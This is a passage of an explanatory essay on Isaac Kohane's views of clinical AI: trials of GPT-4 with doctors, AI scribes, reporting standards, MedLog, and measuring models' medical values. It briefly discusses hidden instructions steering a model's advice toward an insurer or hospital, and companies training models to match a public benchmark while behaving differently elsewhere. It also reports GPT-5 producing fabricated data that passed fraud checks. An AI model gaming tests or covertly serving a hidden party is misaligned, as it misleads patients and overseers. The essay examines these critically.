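|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

In the diagnostic trial, the two groups of doctors differed by 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that this rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. The reviewers add that the trial did not test why GPT-4 helped the doctors so little when it did so well alone. The doctors may have written poor prompts, or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The researchers had refined their own prompt before running GPT-4 alone, so its 92 percent score partly reflects their skill at prompting.

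The management trial did find a benefit, an adjusted 6.5 points. This is the more encouraging result for Kohane, because his wedding example is about management. The researchers give a similar case of a two-centimeter nodule found by chance in a patient's lung. The best plan could be an immediate biopsy for someone unlikely to come back, or just repeated scans for someone with little time left to live. GPT-4 seems to have helped doctors think through questions of this kind. They also spent about two minutes more per case, which would add an hour to the day if a doctor used it that way for thirty patients.

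For the partner approach to work as Kohane describes it, doctors should improve with GPT-4 and also catch its mistakes. The management trial is decent evidence that they improve. If they were also keeping GPT-4's good advice and throwing out the bad, one would hope to see them outscore GPT-4 alone, but they didn't in either trial.

Some people conclude that doctors should let AI work alone. The investor Vinod Khosla and the physician Ezekiel Emanuel argued in *JAMA* in 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors working with AI. They expect that humans who intervene to correct the AI will make its performance worse, according to the summary on Khosla Ventures' *Societal Innovation* page.

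These two trials can't support that conclusion. Human clinicians had already collected and summarized the facts in every case, which is a large part of the job. The graders also gave wrong answers zero points instead of a penalty, so a doctor gained nothing by striking out a dangerous suggestion from GPT-4. The scores could hardly show the main benefit Kohane expects from supervision. A separate analysis of harm in the management trial found little difference. Graders rated 4.2 percent of responses from doctors with GPT-4 as highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9 percent from doctors without it. For a medium likelihood of harm, the figures were 8.5 and 11.4 percent.

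Kohane also expected GPT-4 to bring weaker doctors closer to stronger ones. The diagnostic trial separated residents, who are still training, from fully qualified attending physicians, but it didn't sort doctors by ability. Residents scored 3 points higher with GPT-4, and attendings scored half a point higher. Doctors who already used such models more than once a month gained 5 points, while the others gained nothing. The groups were so small that any of these differences could be due to chance.

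Kohane had in mind a partner that would speak up unprompted, but doctors in the trials had to decide what to type into a chat window. Because the diagnostic result was disappointing, another team wrote instructions to make GPT-4 work more like a colleague and tested that version in a randomized trial, reported in *From Tool to Teammate*.

### AI scribes

In 2023 Kohane correctly predicted software that would listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the clinic note. Two years later he said he had never seen doctors adopt a technology faster, although trials had found that it saved no time. He guessed that doctors in the trials had checked the notes with unusual care because they knew they were being watched, an example of the Hawthorne effect.

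In December 2025 *NEJM AI*, the journal he edits, published a randomized trial by Lukac and colleagues that assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes, DAX or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients* (Isenegger, 2026) reports that Nabla significantly reduced documentation time and mentions no such saving for DAX. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that both scribes improved doctors' well-being by similar amounts on the Mini-Z questionnaire, 2.83 points for DAX and 2.69 for Nabla. DAX also reduced doctors' perceived workload.

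The Nabla result makes Kohane's guess less likely to be the full explanation, since these doctors also knew they were in a trial and still saved time. It also shows why the control group matters. Isenegger cites another study in which burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. That result is much more striking, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the scribe's effect from that of a quieter month or the novelty of a new tool.

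Scribes are built on the same kind of model as GPT-4 but are much easier to test, because they have one job and researchers can time it. It is not yet known whether scribes make patients any healthier, and Kohane's worry about the size of the trial applies to that question.

### What is left after a version change

The management trial ran from 30 November 2023 to 21 April 2024. The researchers posted a first version of the paper on 7 August 2024. *Nature Medicine* accepted it on 10 December 2024 and published it in 2025. By December 2026, OpenAI and its competitors had long since moved to newer models, so the trial's results come from doctors who used a much older model more than two and a half years ago.

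GPT-4's scores are the most out of date, but they are also the easiest to replace, since researchers can run a new model on the old cases in an afternoon. The *Science* study of 76 emergency patients included such tests, with a newer OpenAI model run on cases from both trials. The critic allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that five of that study's six experiments compared the model with doctors from earlier research. Those doctors' scores don't change when OpenAI releases a new model, but they still go out of date, because doctors in late 2023 had little experience with AI. In the diagnostic trial, 14 of the 50 doctors had used a language model once or never.

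The finding that doctors can have a better adviser and not benefit may hold for longer, since it depends on people as well as on the model. A new version could still change the result in either direction, because doctors might trust a more capable model more readily but also be more likely to follow it when it is wrong. Findings about safety are the least likely to carry over, because a new version can make mistakes the old one never made.

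The test materials should stay useful longest. Goh and colleagues took their six vignettes from a set of 105 that has never been made public, so later models are unlikely to have trained on them. Researchers could test each new version on the same cases and run a full trial only for changes big enough to alter how doctors work.

Researchers could also randomize access to whatever version of the model is current, and let it change during the trial. The result would then apply to the decision to give doctors AI, which is closer to the choice hospitals face. If patients did worse, though, the researchers would need something like MedLog to find out which version was responsible.

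## What does he want studies and benchmarks to make public?

A hospital with good records can work out which version of a model gave bad advice, but doctors elsewhere have to rely on what researchers publish. Kohane has some influence over that as editor of *NEJM AI*. Studies of medical AI also rarely report whose values a model's advice reflects, and he has worked on this since 2024.

### The journal's bar for evidence

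When Kohane's journal launched, its executive editor, Charlotte Haug, said AI tools should meet "the same bar for medical evidence" as other clinical interventions, according to NEJM Group. For a drug, that usually means a randomized trial. In 2024 the journal published an editorial by David Ouyang and Joseph Hogan titled "We Need More Randomized Clinical Trials of AI". Ouyang had led the echocardiogram trial, so he knew a trial could work for a single-purpose tool. Kohane didn't sign the editorial, and publishing it doesn't commit him to the view that a trial could certify a general-purpose model.

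He signed the March 2023 editorial by Beam and colleagues that announced the journal. Healthcare Innovation's *New England Journal of Medicine Wades Into Artificial Intelligence* describes two difficulties the editors discussed, the range of AI research and the involvement of companies in much of it. In a passage reprinted in Targeting AI's *The best approaches to integrating AI within the health care system*, the editors note that often only a handful of developers have hands-on experience with the largest models, so they decided to rely on disclosure rather than limit authorship to people without financial interests. Readers can use disclosures to see whom to be careful with, but they need the materials behind a result to check it.

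One of the journal's article types, "Datasets, Benchmarks, and Protocols," is for such materials. According to *New Journal*, a Texas A&M library guide, it covers new datasets, shared benchmarks, and study designs that other researchers could adapt for their own trials. Another type, the case study, is a first-person account of what went wrong and what the authors learned when they put a particular tool to use. Experiences like the one at Brown, where emergency doctors dropped a sepsis algorithm, could be published as case studies.

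One of these benchmark articles, *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy et al., 2025), used script concordance tests, which medical educators designed to examine reasoning under uncertainty. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or plan, adds one new fact, and asks how much that fact should raise or lower confidence in the diagnosis or plan, on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experienced doctors answers first. Candidates then earn credit according to how many panelists chose the same answer, so an answer chosen by a minority of the panel still earns partial credit. An examiner could have scored Kohane's disagreement with GPT-4 over the newborn this way.

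The researchers put 750 such questions to ten models. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored about 68 percent, far below what models of its generation scored on licensing questions. The models matched medical students on several of the tests but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. They also chose −2 and +2 too often, which suggests overconfidence. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

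### Reporting standards

A reporting standard lists what a study must disclose so that readers can judge and repeat it. There is little record of Kohane's personal push for such standards, but he co-authored MI-CLAIM, a checklist for clinical AI that Norgeot, Quer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. Researchers who follow it describe the clinical setting, show that they kept training and test data separate, and compare their model with a baseline. They also report how much they share: they can release all their code, let a third party inspect it, release a packaged version that others can run, or share nothing.

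MI-CLAIM assumes that the researchers built the model, so it is less useful for a commercial model that its maker can withdraw. TRIPOD-LLM (Gallifant and colleagues, 2025), a later standard for language models, asks authors to identify the model and version and to describe their prompts. Readers then know which model produced the results, even if it has since been withdrawn. Kohane did not co-write TRIPOD-LLM or MI-CLAIM-GEN, the 2024 update of MI-CLAIM for generative models.

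His clearer contribution is MedLog, the flight recorder for medical AI. Noori and colleagues point out that reporting standards cover development and controlled evaluation, but not what a model does once a hospital is using it. A MedLog record has nine fields, including the prompts, the user's identity and any user feedback. In Bern, intensive care staff had complained about alarms just after patients arrived. In the log, 16.5 percent of all alarms came in the first hour, at about the same rate in patients who later deteriorated as in those who stayed stable. The hospital stopped sending first-hour alerts to doctors.

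Someone reading a published accuracy figure would never have found that problem. But a MedLog record can identify the patient and the clinician, so a hospital can't simply post its log online. Outsiders will mostly see summaries that the hospital or vendor has chosen.

### Why he wants values measured as well

Accuracy is hard to define when people want different things. A review Kohane co-wrote with Yu and others gives the example of an endocrinologist deciding whether to prescribe growth hormone to an 8-year-old boy whose height is below the third percentile for his age. His growth hormone level after a stimulation test is under 2 nanograms per milliliter. The normal level is above 10 in the United States but above 7 in many other countries. By those cutoffs, a boy with a level of 8 would be deficient in the United States and normal in those other countries, and whoever set each cutoff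 had to decide how many short children to treat.

They then asked GPT-4 about a 14-year-old boy, telling it to act as the physician, the insurer or the parents. Its advice about the same boy changed with the role. More medical knowledge would not have removed the difference, and an examiner would have to choose a role before marking any answer wrong.

GPT-4 was asked to speak for an insurer and did so, which is poor evidence that it has bad values of its own. The worry is that a hospital or software company can put such an instruction where neither doctor nor patient sees it. In December 2025 Kohane said that payers and hospitals were both already using AI in their billing disputes, and that OpenEvidence carried advertisements aimed at doctors. He expected every party to try to influence AI in its own favor.

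A hospital might also want to give a model good values, which is harder than writing an instruction. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), Kohane studied triage, the decision about which patient to see first. His Alignment Compliance Index measures how well a model can be aligned with a given set of preferences. Some models that matched the preferences well at first matched them less well after he tried to align them. Small changes to the preferences also changed how the models ranked, so a hospital couldn't pick the most compliant model once and use it for any set of values.

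### The Human Values Project

Researchers need to know what people would choose before they can tell whether a model's values are unusual. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) calls for an international effort to collect these choices from patients and other laypeople as well as professionals. He wants to record both what people decide and what they think one should decide.

He described one of the project's vignettes in a Harvard Gazette interview, *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans* (Boles, 2026). A woman with severe anorexia is vomiting and her electrolytes look bad, but her heart rate and ECG are normal. She refuses to eat but says she will tomorrow. Doctors split evenly on whether to put in a feeding tube against her will, and so did the AI models. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of a 2026 *NEJM AI* paper, describes a slightly different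 case, a young woman hospitalized with cardiac complications of anorexia. In that case, 47 percent of clinicians put her autonomy first, and 53 percent put the duty to prevent imminent harm first. Answers from the 14 models that responded ranged from forcing treatment to watchful waiting, and some mentioned legal liability.

Kohane told Boles that American doctors care much more about patient autonomy than doctors in East Asia, South America or Central Europe, perhaps because of their education or a fear of lawsuits. The models were "much less pro-autonomy" than the Americans and on average agreed more with doctors elsewhere. He gave no sample sizes for these comparisons.

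*What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), a related paper that Kohane co-authored, reports numbers from a test called ValuePrism. The test has 50 cases, drafted by a language model and reviewed by physicians, each with two options. The researchers tagged each option by whether it promotes, violates or does not affect each of four principles: autonomy (the patient's wishes), beneficence (the patient's good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness between this patient and everyone else). One case asks whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. The researchers did not show the tags to the doctors and models that took the test.

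A single answer can't show which principle was behind it. Someone who lets the psychiatric patient go may care about autonomy or about justice. But the principles come in different combinations across the 50 cases, so a regression can separate them. The researchers score each option +1, 0 or −1 on each principle and subtract the second option's score from the first's, which gives a difference Δ between −2 and 2. They then find the weights w that best fit a person's or model's choices in this equation:

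log-odds of choosing the first option = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Finally, they convert the four weights into shares that add up to 100 percent. The 25 American physicians on the panel, pooled together, gave autonomy 43.7 percent. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the pooled profile than 95 percent of the individual physicians were. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6.1 and 12.8 percent. A share of 6 percent means that autonomy counted for far less than the other principles in explaining a model's choices, not that the model followed the patient's wishes in 6 percent of cases.

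This result is milder than the one Kohane gave the Gazette, since most models resembled at least one American doctor. Both results can be true, because four extreme models would pull down an average and the Gazette figures come from a different set of doctors. But someone who read only the interview would think the problem was more widespread than ValuePrism shows.

The models' consistency is more worrying. The researchers asked each model about each case ten times, and the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in about 82 percent of cases. It was just as consistent on cases that divided the physicians. Rewording a case changed fewer than 9 percent of the answers, against 3 percent when the wording stayed the same. Reversing the values expressed in the case changed 23 percent. This is a sign that models respond to values, as the researchers say, but the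 models still kept their original recommendation about three times in four.

So an even split among models affects patients differently from an even split among doctors. A patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can find another who disagrees. But a hospital usually buys one model, and because the models differ from each other about as much as the doctors do, its choice could decide which side of the feeding-tube question all its patients hear. Kohane made the same point to Boles, returning to his wedding example.

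ValuePrism's finer details are not very reliable. When other physicians redid the tags without seeing the originals, the top-ranked principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, though the order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. An earlier version of the paper, with 20 physicians, flagged three models as outliers instead of four. The panel was a convenience sample drawn mainly from academic medical centers, and nobody in the test could ask the patient a question or call a colleague. OpenAI paid for part of the research, though its GPT 5.2 was among the outliers.

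### Labels for values

"The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI," a 2026 *NEJM AI* paper by Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, proposes that every clinical model carry a "Values In the Model" label. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* credits Kohane with leading the paper. Because he also edits the journal, the paper's acceptance there is less reassuring than acceptance elsewhere would be.

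Kohane and his coauthors imagine a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A model set up by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation. The label they propose would disclose any such tuning and report how the model's choices on a library of vignettes compare with those of clinicians, patients, insurers and others. They argue that training on more hospital records would not solve the problem, because those records already reflect what hospitals were paid to do.

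Basu (2026), a physician outside the project, objected in March that nobody had the data to fill in such a label. He tested how four model families respond when patients state their values, using vignettes derived from 98,759 Medicaid encounter notes. ValuePrism, which came out two months later, supplies some of the missing data. But it compares models with doctors, and the proposed label would also need data on the choices of patients and insurers.

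A label for the underlying model could also mislead, because a single instruction was enough to change the advice in the growth-hormone case. A hospital would have to test the product as installed, including the vendor's instructions, and retest it after each version change.

Even an accurate label doesn't settle what the values should be. When someone at a 2025 conference asked whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code, Kohane said models can and should be adjusted to local differences, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). But matching a model to the average patient in Boston won't help a Bostonian who disagrees with the average. Mount Sinai's *A Thoughtful Way to Adopt AI in Health Care* describes his answer, which is to build personal models that can flag when an individual doesn't fit the general rule.

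### Public cases and private ones

If researchers publish their benchmark, others can repeat the test, compare new models with old ones and dispute particular questions. But developers can also train on it, either deliberately or because they collected it with other text from the internet. A high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues expect this to happen to any widely used benchmark and recommend replacing the vignettes periodically. The MedHELM team and the researchers behind the GPT-4 diagnostic trial instead kept some of their cases private. This protects the test but requires readers to trust whoever holds the cases.

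Chandak and colleagues released everything, including the cases, the models' raw responses and the physicians' anonymized answers. Their cases have no right answer to memorize, so leakage would do less obvious damage than on an exam. A company could still train its model to copy the physicians on those 50 cases and leave its behavior unchanged everywhere else. I think the most useful part of the release is the software that generates the cases, which others can use to make new ones, although physicians would have to review them.

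### Two tests of publishing

All of this assumes that the published data are real. Peer Review Congress (2025) lists a talk by Kohane in Chicago on 5 September 2025. In it he presented data he had made up, which suggested that journals were more likely to withdraw papers whose authors had a high h-index, a count of how many heavily cited papers a researcher has written. Statistical tests indicated that the data were probably fake, and Kohane confirmed this. After several tries, he had then used GPT-5 to produce a cleaner set that supported the same claim and passed every test.

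He was one determined expert with a simple dataset, and "every test" presumably means every test he ran. This is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes that open data will keep researchers honest. Sharing data lets others find mistakes, but a fraud can share fabricated data. An editor would need to trace the numbers back to patient records, registries or participants to catch the fraud.

*NEJM AI* nevertheless lets authors use AI. When the journal started, *Science* had banned it, but Kohane's editorial board persuaded him to allow it as long as authors declare it and stand behind the results. He says the journal publishes scientific results rather than literature, and that AI helps researchers whose first language isn't English.

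The journal has also tried AI as a reviewer. In *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*, the abstract for his Chicago talk, Kohane predicted that the use of AI in reviewing would accelerate rapidly. For the trial run, the editors picked preprints they thought had a good chance of acceptance and promised the authors a decision within seven days if they agreed to AI review. One human editor and two AIs reviewed each paper. Kohane described how this worked for two papers on randomized trials of AI scribes. The human editor recommended publication with minor revisions. One AI concentrated on the statistics and the other on whether the results would apply elsewhere, and Kohane found no mistakes in either AI's review. The editorial board discussed the papers and accepted both. The journal planned to publish the reviews alongside them, and Kohane said it also shares the prompts.

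Publishing the reviews and prompts, as he asks other researchers to do, lets readers judge whether the AIs' comments were any good. As a test of reviewing, though, the experiment has the weaknesses of his early sessions with GPT-4. The editors chose papers they expected to accept, so the AIs never had to turn down a bad one, and two papers are too few to show how often the AIs would miss an error. A harder test would be to give the same reviewers a mix of honest papers and one built on data like his GPT-5 set, and see whether any of them noticed the problem.
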